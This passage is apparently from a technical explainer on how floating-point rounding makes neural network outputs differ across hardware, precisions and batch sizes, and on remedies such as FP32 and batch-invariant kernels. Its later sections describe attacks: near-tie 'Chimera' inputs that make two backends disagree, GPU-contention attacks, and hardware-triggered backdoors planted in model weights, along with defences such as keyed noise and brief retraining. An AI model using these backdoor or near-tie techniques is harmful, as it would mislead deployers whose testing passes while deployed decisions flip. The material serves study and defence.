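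| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

If 12 values have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the highest and lowest are at least 17.5 points apart. On a test with 30 problems, that means the best configuration solved at least six more problems than the worst, with the same weights and questions. People often quote the 9.15 as a variation of "up to 9%", which understates the difference.

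A test this small exaggerates the effect, since each changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models, which is still about as large as many improvements that papers report. In FP32 it was at most 0.23 points.

Rounding affects reasoning models more, partly because their answers are longer. These models also seem to have more near-ties per token. Yuan and colleagues found that the models' top two tokens often had almost equal probabilities. On MATH500, more than 90% of the Qwen reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere among the 12 configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

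Sampling tokens at random and averaging over several runs doesn't entirely remove the variation caused by rounding. With four sampled answers per problem on MATH500, the standard deviation of average accuracy across configurations was 0.3 to 0.6 points in BF16 and 0.03 to 0.33 in FP32. The pattern was less regular on AIME, where the Qwen reasoning model's accuracy, with 64 samples per problem, varied more in FP32 than in BF16. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems.

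### The boundary at the scale of rounding

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined what happens when the input changes by about as little as the number format allows. They added a vector $\epsilon v$, where $v$ has length 1, to the token vectors of a prompt, and measured

$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\|f(x + \epsilon v) - f(x)\|_2}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $f$ is the last internal vector before the logits. In exact arithmetic, $D$ would settle at the slope of $f$ in the direction $v$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. On a real machine they found three regimes instead:

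- For large changes, such as $\epsilon = 0.1$, $D$ depends on the direction much as the slopes predict. Islam and colleagues call this regime signal-dominated.
- For much smaller changes, around $10^{-10}$ in FP32, rounding errors outweigh the effect of the change itself. $D$ becomes very large and hardly depends on the direction. They call this regime chaotic.
- Below a threshold that varies with the input, the change disappears in rounding and the output stays the same to the last bit.

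As the input moves along a line in tiny steps, the output therefore looks like a staircase, with long plateaus and occasional jumps. The median step did not change the output, while the average ratio of output change to step size was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million because the steps were so small. The jumps were small too, and the output vector never moved more than 0.015 from where it started. The average logit gap was between 0.5 and 1 nat, and in three of the four sets of prompts it stayed the same to four decimal places throughout. Jumps of this size can change the model's answer only when the input is already extremely close to a tie.

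Islam and colleagues constructed such an input from the prompt "The capital of France is", where one token would normally have a clear lead, by shifting the prompt's token vectors until the top two logits were almost equal. In each of three planes through that point, they laid a grid with steps of $10^{-10}$, extending $10^{-8}$ in each direction, and recorded which of the two tokens had the higher logit at each grid point. The winning token differed between 15.4% to 16.3% of neighbouring pairs, and each plane contained around 800 regions. A straight boundary would make two regions and divide at most about 0.5% of neighbouring pairs on a grid of this size.

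The 16% describes the surroundings of one artificial near-tie, reached by moving token vectors to positions that no real text produces, so it is not a rate for ordinary prompts. It does show that the decision boundary, which looks smooth at larger scales, can break up into specks at the scale of rounding. Islam and colleagues also suggest that this instability explains many failures of systems in which several models work together, but they didn't test any such system.

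The regimes also appeared in BF16 at larger values of $\epsilon$ and in 64-bit arithmetic at smaller ones. Higher precision therefore shrinks the region where rounding determines the outcome but doesn't eliminate it.

### Computing with more digits

FP32 is the simplest remedy and works across different types of GPU, but a close enough tie can still flip, as 2.2% of the MATH500 answers did. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) measured slowdowns of 4.2 to 13.1 times per token, which occur because the fast matrix circuits on current chips need 16-bit inputs. Their method, HEAL, imitates higher precision on those circuits and adds 70 to 120% to the time per token.

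Yuan and colleagues proposed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Only near-ties flip, so Du and colleagues used the extra precision only there. They recomputed the final matrix multiplication in FP32 whenever the gap fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of positions. This added less than 4% to the running time and raised the share of identical BF16 and FP16 outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more. Extending the FP32 recomputation further back into the model reduced agreement from 63% to 44%.

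To save work, a language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for all earlier tokens. Khan and R found that recomputing a near-tied token with the reference method may not be enough, because this cache still contains numbers that were rounded differently. When they made this correction during speculative decoding, 58 of 100 outputs still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without it. Rebuilding the cache each time reduced the number to zero, but took 7.2 passes through the model per token instead of one.

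### Fixing the order of operations

The alternative is to leave the rounding errors in place and make them the same every time. A kernel is a routine that performs one operation on a GPU. Let $K(B)$ be its output for a batch $B$, and let an input $x$ occupy position $i$ in batch $B$ and position $j$ in batch $B'$. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines the kernel as batch-invariant if

$$K(B)_i = K(B')_j$$

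to the last bit, for every $x$ and every pair of batches that contain it. The definition assumes that the hardware and software stay the same.

Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three transformer operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For matrix multiplication, they used one fixed block layout for every batch size, which reduced its speed by about 20%. Attention is harder because it sums over all earlier tokens and, when there are few requests, is slow unless several cores share each sum. The usual software splits each sum into a number of pieces that depends on the load, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 or two of 500. Thinking Machines instead fixed the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens are always divided into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and the additions are always grouped the same way.

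With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the approach within weeks. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one. The deterministic mode slowed inference by an average of 34% with the two faster attention routines. At that time, the guarantee of identical outputs covered only one or two GPUs.

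DeepSeek went further and used batch-invariant kernels to both train and deploy its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Its engineers wrote two attention kernels. One computes each sequence on a single core, and the other spreads a sequence over several cores when some would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the same order. They report that this adds negligible overhead, and that their matrix multiplication matches or beats the performance of the usual split sums in most major cases.

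One reason for companies to want this is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is updated using their scores. Usually one program generates the answers and another updates the weights. If the two round differently, the updates apply to a slightly different model from the one that generated the answers. In a BF16 training run by Xin and colleagues, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard software, but reached 0.843 when both programs produced bit-for-bit identical results. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse and could also prevent it by statistically correcting for the mismatch.

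On a shared server, batch-invariant kernels can slow down every request. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests in SGLang's normal mode. When one of the 11 needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels and then recomputes it in windows of fixed size, where the order of addition doesn't vary. If a token differs, the software goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need reproducible output can skip the check.

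Xin and colleagues based their system, Detent, on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving software causes problems by switching between them as the load changes. Detent fixes the values that determine this choice and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. If the traffic changes and the settings don't, Detent can be much slower, up to 4.17 times in one test.

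| Remedy | Reported cost | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | 2 to 13 times the time, twice the memory | Flips are rare, even between GPU types, but still possible |
| LayerCast | A third less memory than full FP32 | Much the same as FP32 |
| FP32 for the final step at near-ties | Under 4% more time | Fewer flips between BF16 and FP16, at small batch sizes |
| Deterministic modes of serving software | 1.2 to 10 times the time | Identical bits whatever the load, within one deployment |
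| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time, if tuned to the traffic | Identical bits whatever the load, within one deployment |
| LLM-42 | Grows with the share of requests checked | Identical tokens for the chosen requests, within one deployment |

A deployment here means one combination of model, GPU type, number of GPUs and software version. The guarantee ends when any of these changes, and with Detent even new settings can change the text. A fixed order is the better remedy for repeating your own experiment, and FP32 is better for reproducing another laboratory's result on different machines.

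Reproducible output can still be fragile. Fixing the order of addition makes the model resolve a near-tie between tokens the same way every time, but the gap between their scores stays as small as before. Khan and R also padded every pass to the same width, which made speculative and ordinary decoding give identical text for all 100 prompts. That text differed from their original reference on 66 of the prompts, although the reference was also repeatable.

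## What can an adversary do with a near-tie?

Rounding error alone flips a network's decision only when the top two class scores are nearly tied, but an adversary can search for an input that produces such a near-tie. Near-boundary optimisation adjusts the input until the gap between the two scores is smaller than the numerical deviation between two computations, so the deviation determines which class wins. The same model then labels that input differently on two machines.

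An ordinary attack succeeds anywhere beyond the boundary, but an input that makes two machines disagree has to land in the thin strip between their boundaries. In the first worked example, that strip was 0.0000002 wide. DeepFool's 2% overshoot would carry the same input 0.0008 past the boundary, 4,000 times the width of the strip.

Many ordinary attacks push an input as far into the wrong class as the perturbation limit allows, because it is then more likely to fool other models too. A near-tie is less reliable in this way, but it can make two copies of the same system disagree. Suppose a company screens pictures on its servers and again on its customers' phones. An ordinary adversarial example would probably get past both checks, but a near-tie can pass one and fail the other. An engineer who then investigates it on the device that classifies it correctly will see nothing unusual.

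### Early searches for disagreement

*TensorFuzz* (2018) compared two versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits, one using 32-bit arithmetic and the other 16-bit. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. A guided search then repeatedly altered test images, by at most 0.4 per pixel, and found disagreements for 70% of the images it started from. Random search with the same number of alterations found none.

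*A Tale of Two Models* (2022) studied networks that developers had converted to 8-bit integers to run on small devices. An ordinary attack on the converted network usually fooled the original as well. The paper's own attack, DIVA, fooled the converted network with much less effect on the original, so an operator who tests only the original could easily miss it. This conversion changes a network's scores far more than adding the same numbers in a different order does, so DIVA could target a comparatively wide range of inputs on which the two networks disagree.

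The first search to use only the rounding differences between processors came from Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*. They adapted the fast gradient sign method so that it homes in on the boundary:

$$x_i = x_{i-1} + l\,\alpha\,\delta_{\text{conf}}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x m).$$

Here $m$ is the model, $\alpha$ is a step size and $\delta_{\text{conf}}$ is the difference between the two highest class probabilities. The steps therefore get shorter as the input approaches a tie. The factor $l$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and changes sign whenever the input crosses the boundary, which reverses the direction of the next step. The search stops when $\delta_{\text{conf}}$ falls below $10^{-8}$, or after 300 steps.

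The network classified one of the resulting pictures as a 9 on an Intel processor and as a 4 on an AMD processor. The winning class led by about 0.000001 on the Intel processor and 0.0000002 on the AMD. For a picture of clothing, the AMD processor computed exactly equal probabilities for the top two classes, and the software returned class 0. On the Intel processor, class 4 was slightly ahead. In batches of 100 attempts, labels differed between processors for 48% of handwritten digits, 12% of clothing pictures from the Fashion-MNIST collection and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

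In a second paper, *iNNformant*, the same team (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) attempted a harder task. They wanted to identify the processor a model runs on, so they searched for pictures that one of four processor types labels differently from the other three. They first approached the boundary on a local machine, then refined the picture with predictions and gradients from all four types. This worked for 70.5% of 400 Fashion-MNIST pictures and 28.25% of 400 CIFAR-10 pictures. On ImageNet, with its larger pictures and a larger model, they found none in a reasonable time.

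### Obstacles to the search

An adversary cannot maximise the difference between two machines' scores by following its gradient, because at the scale of rounding the scores change in steps and the difference has no usable gradient. Machine-learning software computes the gradients of the intended function, not of its rounding errors, and these are nearly the same on both machines. The adversary can use them to reach the decision boundary, but not to find the inputs on which the machines disagree.

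Real inputs add a second difficulty because they come in coarse steps. The boundary samples in *iNNformant* had pixel values with many decimal places, whereas an ordinary picture file has only 256 levels per value. The best samples had a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 70 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of

$$10^{-70/20} \approx 0.0003,$$

or about a twelfth of a brightness step. Saving such a picture in an ordinary 8-bit format would mostly restore the original pixels. Schlögl and colleagues left open whether boundary samples could survive this.

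Many valid pictures lie near the boundary. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Choosing ten of them and moving each up or down by one step gives about $2 \cdot 10^{31}$ different pictures, each with a slightly different gap. If only one in a trillion of these fell between the boundaries of two machines, there would still be $2 \cdot 10^{19}$ of them, though finding one is hard.

### Chimera examples

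In their 2025 paper, Möller and colleagues showed how to search among valid inputs. They call the results Chimera examples. Let $S$ be the set of valid inputs, such as 8-bit pictures, and let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the classification functions that one model has on $n$ different backends. A Chimera example is an input $\bar x \in S$ with

$$h_i(\bar x) \ne h_j(\bar x) \quad \text{for all } i \ne j.$$

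This means that two backends must give different labels, and three backends must give three different labels. Möller and colleagues also show pictures that meet the condition for three.

Their search gives each backend $i$ a different target class $y_i$ and takes steps that lower the average loss:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell\big(f_i(\bar x_k),\, y_i\big), \qquad \bar x_k = q(x_k).$$

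The function $q$ rounds the picture to the nearest valid one. The search keeps the unrounded picture $x_k$, in which small steps can add up, but computes the scores and gradients from the rounded picture $\bar x_k$. After each step it checks whether the labels conflict.

The different targets lead the search to a tie. Suppose there are two classes and two backends, and that the loss is the usual cross-entropy. Let $g$ be the gap, positive for class 1, and $p$ the probability of class 1. The loss for the backend with target class 1 has gradient $-(1-p)\nabla g$, and the loss for the backend with target class 2 has gradient $p\,\nabla g$. Since $p$ and $\nabla g$ are almost the same on both backends, the average is

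$$\tfrac12\big(p - (1-p)\big)\nabla g = \big(p - \tfrac12\big)\nabla g.$$

Each step moves the gap toward zero, whichever class is ahead. The factor falls from 0.4 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.001 at $p = 0.501$, and is zero at an exact tie. The search therefore settles near the tie without needing the gradient of the rounding error.

Möller and colleagues tested six widely used libraries for matrix arithmetic. Five run on CPUs (OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL and Apple Accelerate) and one on Nvidia GPUs (cuBLAS). All computations used FP32 and a batch size of one. For every pair of libraries, they started from 1,024 test pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 128 from ImageNet. Each search took 2,000 steps towards the boundary on one library, then up to 3,000 steps using both. The table shows how often the searches found a Chimera example.

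| Pictures | Network | Two CPU libraries | A CPU library and cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Two fully connected layers | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNetV2-S | 27–44% | 100% |

The high rates for cuBLAS probably come more from convolutions than from the library itself. In PyTorch, all the CPU versions appear to use the same convolution code, so they differ only in the fully connected layers. The GPU version has its own convolution code, which adds a much larger deviation. The small Fashion-MNIST network has no convolutions, and cuBLAS makes little difference there.

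Computing the gradients from valid pictures mattered most where the deviations were small. Möller and colleagues compared their full method with a version that used unrounded pictures for the gradients and rounded the pictures only to check for a conflict. For pairs of CPU libraries, the full method found about 2.2 times as many examples on CIFAR-10 and between 1.1 and 7 times as many on Fashion-MNIST. For pairs that included the GPU, the full method was 1 to 2% worse.

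They also compared their search with three simpler methods: the boundary-sample search from 2021, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and binary search, which repeatedly halves the distance between two pictures from different classes.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, CPU libraries | CIFAR-10, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera search | 19.19% | 13.61% | 95.26% |
| Binary search | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 18.14% |
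| Boundary samples | 0% | 1.41% | 67.38% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 0% | 1.76% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that crosses one function's boundary. Its poor results show how much this differs from finding an input on which two functions disagree. Binary search can get as close to the boundary as the number format allows, but it searches only one line through image space, and rounding the result to valid pixel values usually moves it out of the strip.

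### How large are the regions of disagreement?

Möller and colleagues tested whether Chimera examples are isolated accidents that disappear if one digit changes. They added random noise, measured in FP32 ULPs, to each example they had found and counted how often the two libraries still disagreed. For this test they dropped the requirement that the picture be valid.

Almost all the examples lay in larger regions of disagreement, which the paper calls pockets. For pairs of CPU libraries, the pockets rarely extended beyond 100 ULP. On CIFAR-10, pockets for pairs that included the GPU extended up to about 100,000 ULP.

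For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, one ULP is about 0.00000006. A pocket of 100 ULP is therefore less than a six-hundredth of a brightness step wide, while one of 100,000 ULP is about one and a half steps wide. This helps to explain the difference in success rates, because a valid picture is much more likely to land in a pocket as wide as the spacing between valid pictures. Measured straight across the boundary, the pockets are narrower than these figures, because the effects of random noise on thousands of pixels mostly cancel.

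### Moving the boundary or hiding it

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked pictures correctly, is the standard defence against adversarial examples. Möller and colleagues trained their networks on examples from projected gradient descent and found that this lowered the success of the Chimera search by 30 to 40%. Running the first phase of the search for longer restored some of that success. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from ordinary pictures, so the search takes longer to reach it, but two libraries still place the boundary slightly differently.

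Their own defence, keyed noise, leaves the network unchanged. Before classifying an input $x$, the software adds a small amount of noise that depends on the input and on a secret key $s$:

$$h_i(x) = \arg\max_k\, f_i\big(x + \zeta_d(x, s)\big)_k.$$

The function $\zeta_d$ produces random-looking noise of size $d$ ULP. The same input and key always produce the same noise, so the system remains deterministic and an attacker can't average the noise away by submitting the same picture repeatedly. Submitting a slightly different picture doesn't help much either, because it receives different noise. If $d$ is larger than the pockets, the noise moves a carefully placed picture out of its pocket.

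Möller and colleagues set $d$ to 1,000 ULP for Fashion-MNIST and 100,000 ULP for CIFAR-10. Neither value reduced accuracy on the test set. The attacker knew the model, the libraries and the size of the noise, and searched using their own key instead of the secret one.

| Test | No defence | Keyed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 19.20% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, CPU libraries | 18.04% | 0.69% |
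| CIFAR-10, CPU and GPU | 95.26% | 0.00% |

The paper gives two undefended rates for CIFAR-10 on CPU libraries, 18.04% here and 13.61% in the comparison with simpler methods. Keyed noise prevents an attacker from targeting the regions of disagreement, but those regions still exist. An ordinary picture is as likely as before to fall into one, and anyone who learns the key can search for them as if there were no defence.

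A more thorough solution is to make the machines compute the same numbers, so that no input can make their decisions differ. Cooper and colleagues tested a method called ReproFuse on language models. Between two types of GPU, A100 and L40S, the logits were identical to the last bit at 98.4% of 3.4 million positions for one model, and at practically all positions for two others. But these tests used ordinary questions, whereas an adversary would concentrate on the positions where the last bits still differ.

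### Steering the order of addition

An attacker may be able to influence the rounding without changing the input or the model. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) ran a second program on the same GPU as a classifier. If the classifier uses atomic additions, the extra load changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding error.

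One experiment tested a linear classifier on inputs at increasing distances from its decision boundary, up to 3,000 tiny steps away. A simulation that tried many orders of addition found some that changed the decision at distances up to about 2,400 steps, while a thousand ordinary runs produced no changes beyond 700. The attack then ran matrix multiplications in the background and searched for the matrix size that most often produced the label the attacker wanted. With the best size, the classifier returned that label in at least 82.7% of runs. The attack stopped working at 2,400 steps, where no order of addition could change the decision.

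They then tested graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. The standard software for these models uses atomic additions by default. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 500, averaged over 100 trained models. For the second row, they started from inputs that an ordinary attack had already moved towards the boundary.

| Inputs | Ordinary runs | With background load | Worst order found |
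|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Moved towards the boundary | 316 | 303 | 298 |

The last column comes from an optimisation that searched for the most damaging order of addition, whether or not a real GPU would use it. The background load did nearly as much damage. Shanmugavelu and colleagues counted an answer as changed only if at least 75% of 1,000 runs were wrong. The largest loss of accuracy they reported was 4.6%. For several other attack sizes, the background load changed nothing.

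This attack takes a lot of computation. For each input, the search for a matrix size took up to 100 rounds of 1,000 runs, and the best size varied erratically from one input to the next. It also works only on models that use atomic additions, which language models rarely do. Still, programs from different customers can share a GPU in a data centre, so the same kind of disturbance could occur by accident.

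### Making the rounding error larger

An attacker could try to enlarge the deviation instead of shrinking the gap. In *Induced Numerical Instability*, Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026) tried this on multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. They started from the fact that larger numbers have larger rounding errors.

They state this as a bound for a function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$. If $\hat y$ is the computed result and $u$ is again half the step just above 1, then

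$$\|\hat y - f(x)\| \le L\,u\,\|x\| + u\,\|f(x)\| + O(u^2).$$

The first term comes from rounding the input, an error that $f$ can magnify by a factor of up to $L$, and the second comes from rounding the result. Both errors grow with the size of the numbers, so Wong and colleagues altered each picture to make the intermediate results throughout the model as large as possible. They changed no pixel value by more than 16 of its 255 brightness steps.

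For Idefics3-8B, a standard measure of caption quality fell from 0.664 to 0.273. Random noise within the same limits lowered it only to 0.649. When asked which town a photograph showed, the model changed its answer from the correct one, Burnaby, to Newark. Performance fell by about 13% on average across all models and tasks, but some results hardly changed. For example, the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on one set of questions went from 0.747 to 0.746.

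Wong and colleagues created altered pictures for LLaVA in FP16 and then ran the model on them in other formats. These results don't establish that rounding caused the damage.

| Task | Format | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | FP16 | 1.25 | 0.912 |
| Captions | FP32 | 1.25 | 0.906 |
| Questions | FP16 | 0.771 | 0.708 |
| Questions | FP32 | 0.771 | 0.727 |

The rounding error grew during the search, as a comparison of FP16 and FP32 runs of Idefics3 confirmed, but most of the harm must come from changes that would also occur in exact arithmetic. If rounding were the main cause, switching to the much finer steps of FP32 should have removed nearly all of the damage, but it didn't improve the captions at all and recovered less than a third of the loss on the questions. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harm doesn't depend on rounding, and call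 this effect function-level instability. The altered pictures resemble ordinary adversarial examples in this respect. The main results compare them only with random noise, so it is unclear whether they do more or less harm than an ordinary attack of the same size.

### Backdoors triggered by hardware

A Chimera example is an image chosen to suit a model. A model's supplier can also do the reverse and alter the weights so that a chosen image is nearly tied. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues studied this in their 2026 paper on hardware-triggered backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only under certain conditions. The condition is usually a pattern in the input, but here it is the type of GPU. A company might test a downloaded model on one type and deploy it on another, and the chosen image would get the correct label in testing and a wrong one in use.

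Möller and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers on five Nvidia configurations: an H100, an A100, a virtual GPU on an A100 chip, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For every pair, they made 100 attempts, each with a different image and a fresh copy of the model. In FP32, they report success rates above 94% in every case except ResNet-18 on the A100 and the virtual A100, where the results were identical and the attack had no numerical difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to expose them.

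For the vision transformer, a near-tie alone was enough for the ordinary differences between two GPUs to flip the decision in 56% of attempts. The complete attack succeeded in 96%.

FP32 prevents most accidental flips but not adversarial ones, because the attacker can make the gap as small as the number format requires. Attack success rates were nearly 100% in FP16 and BF16, only slightly higher than in FP32.

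An attacker can also make a model give the wrong label on one chosen GPU and the correct label on all the others. This succeeded in 90 to 99% of attempts for ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, and in 64 to 93% for the vision transformer, depending on the GPU. The success rate stayed above 50% when the attack targeted up to four images at once, but the attack was ineffective on larger sets because the same weights have to produce a near-tie for every image.

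In related attacks, the malicious behaviour depends on the software used. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave normally until they are compiled, and *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models.

### Defences against altered models

Random noise can remove the near-tie. The backdoors survived input noise of up to about 1,000 ULP but failed rapidly beyond that. For a bright pixel, 1,000 ULP is only about a sixty-sixth of a brightness step, so noise far too weak to see can be an effective defence. The chosen image must also reach the model almost unchanged. Resizing or recompressing it would normally alter it by much more than 1,000 ULP and make the attack fail, unless the attacker had allowed for that step in advance.

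When the batch size was changed, the backdoor's success rate stayed near 100%, fell to around 50% or 20%, or dropped almost to zero, depending on the model, the pair of GPUs and the new batch size. A user who changes the batch size can't tell from that alone whether the backdoor still works.

Möller and colleagues also ran the altered FP32 models in mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format. Finally, they trained the models a little further on ordinary pictures. The table shows how many of the backdoors still worked.

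| Change | Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of further training | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
| Three steps | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0.00% |

A single training step on 256 pictures with a small learning rate removed most backdoors, because even a slight change in the weights usually moves the gap by more than the tiny difference between two GPUs' results. Möller and colleagues recommend deliberately changing the model this way, since incidental changes in how a user runs it don't reliably remove a backdoor.

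### What the attacker has to know

Both the Chimera search and the backdoors assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights. To find a Chimera example, the attacker must also be able to run the model on the libraries in question. Möller and colleagues chose this strong attacker partly to test their defences properly. They also argue that secrecy is weak protection, because few companies treat the name of a software library as confidential.

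The attacker must also know which devices the victim uses and how the victim uses them. An image tuned to the difference between two libraries may not produce different decisions with another pair. Both sets of experiments also used a batch size of one, whereas a busy server groups requests in ways an outsider can't predict. For a backdoor, the attacker must also get the victim to install the altered model and must choose the few target images in advance.

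Text restricts the search further, because tokens can't change by small amounts. Wang and colleagues ran the closest equivalent, a search for text that gives different results in BF16 and FP16, but the deviation between two 16-bit formats is much larger than between two libraries that both use FP32.

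## How does activation patching find the layer that caused a flip?

When two devices give the same input different labels, an engineer can record every layer's output on both and look for where the values diverge. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) did this for an image classifier in TensorFlow and in CNTK, another machine-learning framework. The first activations differed only slightly, but the differences grew with depth. The TensorFlow version predicted class 0 with a score of 5.757, and the CNTK version predicted class 8 with a score of 4.967. Class 0 therefore scored at least 0.79 lower in CNTK, which is much more than FP32 rounding normally causes, so the two versions probably differed in other ways too.

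This kind of comparison shows differences growing, but it doesn't identify the layer that caused the flip. Activation patching tests for the cause by replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and measuring how the output changes.

### Inherited and local differences

Let $d_i$ be the difference between two devices' activations after layer $i$. To first order,

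$$d_i = J_i\,d_{i-1} + e_i.$$

The matrix $J_i$ holds the slopes of layer $i$, so $J_i\,d_{i-1}$ is the output difference caused by the difference in the layer's input. The local deviation $e_i$ is the difference that appears when both devices run the layer on the same input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 10 and both devices compute it identically. An input difference of 0.001 then becomes 0.01, and comparing activations would wrongly identify this layer as a source of error.

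Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, tried to find the layers that amplify differences. They ran medical image models on a single GPU and in serving software that spreads the work over several. For each module (a small building block of a layer), they computed the mean absolute difference $\mu_i$ between the two runs and compared it with $M_i$, the largest such difference in any earlier module. They scored each module by the relative increase, essentially $\mu_i / M_i - 1$. The layer that multiplies by 10 would score about 9, so a module can score high without introducing any error of its own.

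Wang and colleagues then ran the 5% of modules with the highest scores in a more precise format such as FP32. Averaged over 16 combinations of model and software, the share of images for which a deliberate search found conflicting answers fell from 56% to 21%. The benefit was uneven, and for one model served with vLLM the rate fell only from 93% to 86%. Extra precision may help in any module, so comparing these results with those for randomly chosen modules would test the score better.

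*Ekka* (2026) describes a tool for finding bugs in serving software. The tool divides the tested software's deviation by the error that trusted software makes in low precision, then looks for the earliest component from which this ratio stays high. This suits bugs because they have a definite location. Rounding happens in every layer, so a flip caused by rounding may not start at any one component.

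One can measure $e_i$ itself by giving both versions of a layer the same input. PyTorch's *torch.ao.ns._numeric_suite* does this to compare low-precision layers with the originals. But the size of $e_i$ alone doesn't determine its effect on the decision. As with any rounding error, that effect is about $u_i \cdot e_i$, where $u_i$ is the gradient of the gap between the two contested classes with respect to the layer's output. With $u_i = (3, 4)$, a deviation of $(0.004, -0.003)$ has no effect, because $0.012 - 0.012 = 0$. A deviation of $(0.0006, 0.0008)$ is only a fifth as long, but it moves the gap by 0.005.

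### Replacing one activation

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated parts of a language model as intermediate variables. In their example, the model made "he" 0.14 times as probable as "she" after "The nurse said that". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" and set only that neuron to the value it has when the word is "man".

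Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used three runs to find where a model retrieves facts. The clean run completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gives a wrong answer. The third run has the same noise, but restores one internal vector $h$ to its clean value. The indirect effect of $h$ is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $o$:

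$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, clean } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At this token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention.

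The result depends partly on how one corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and recommend replacing words where possible.

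### Changing devices partway through

In their 2026 paper on hardware-triggered backdoors, Möller and colleagues applied activation patching to runs of a model on two GPUs. Both runs use the same weights and image, so nobody has to design a corrupted input, and the patched activations are ones the model really produces for that image.

Call the devices A and B, and let $a$ and $b$ be the classes they predict. The experiment runs layers 1 to $i$ on A, copies the result to B, and runs the remaining layers there. It records the logit difference at the end,

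$$\delta(i) = f_a - f_b.$$

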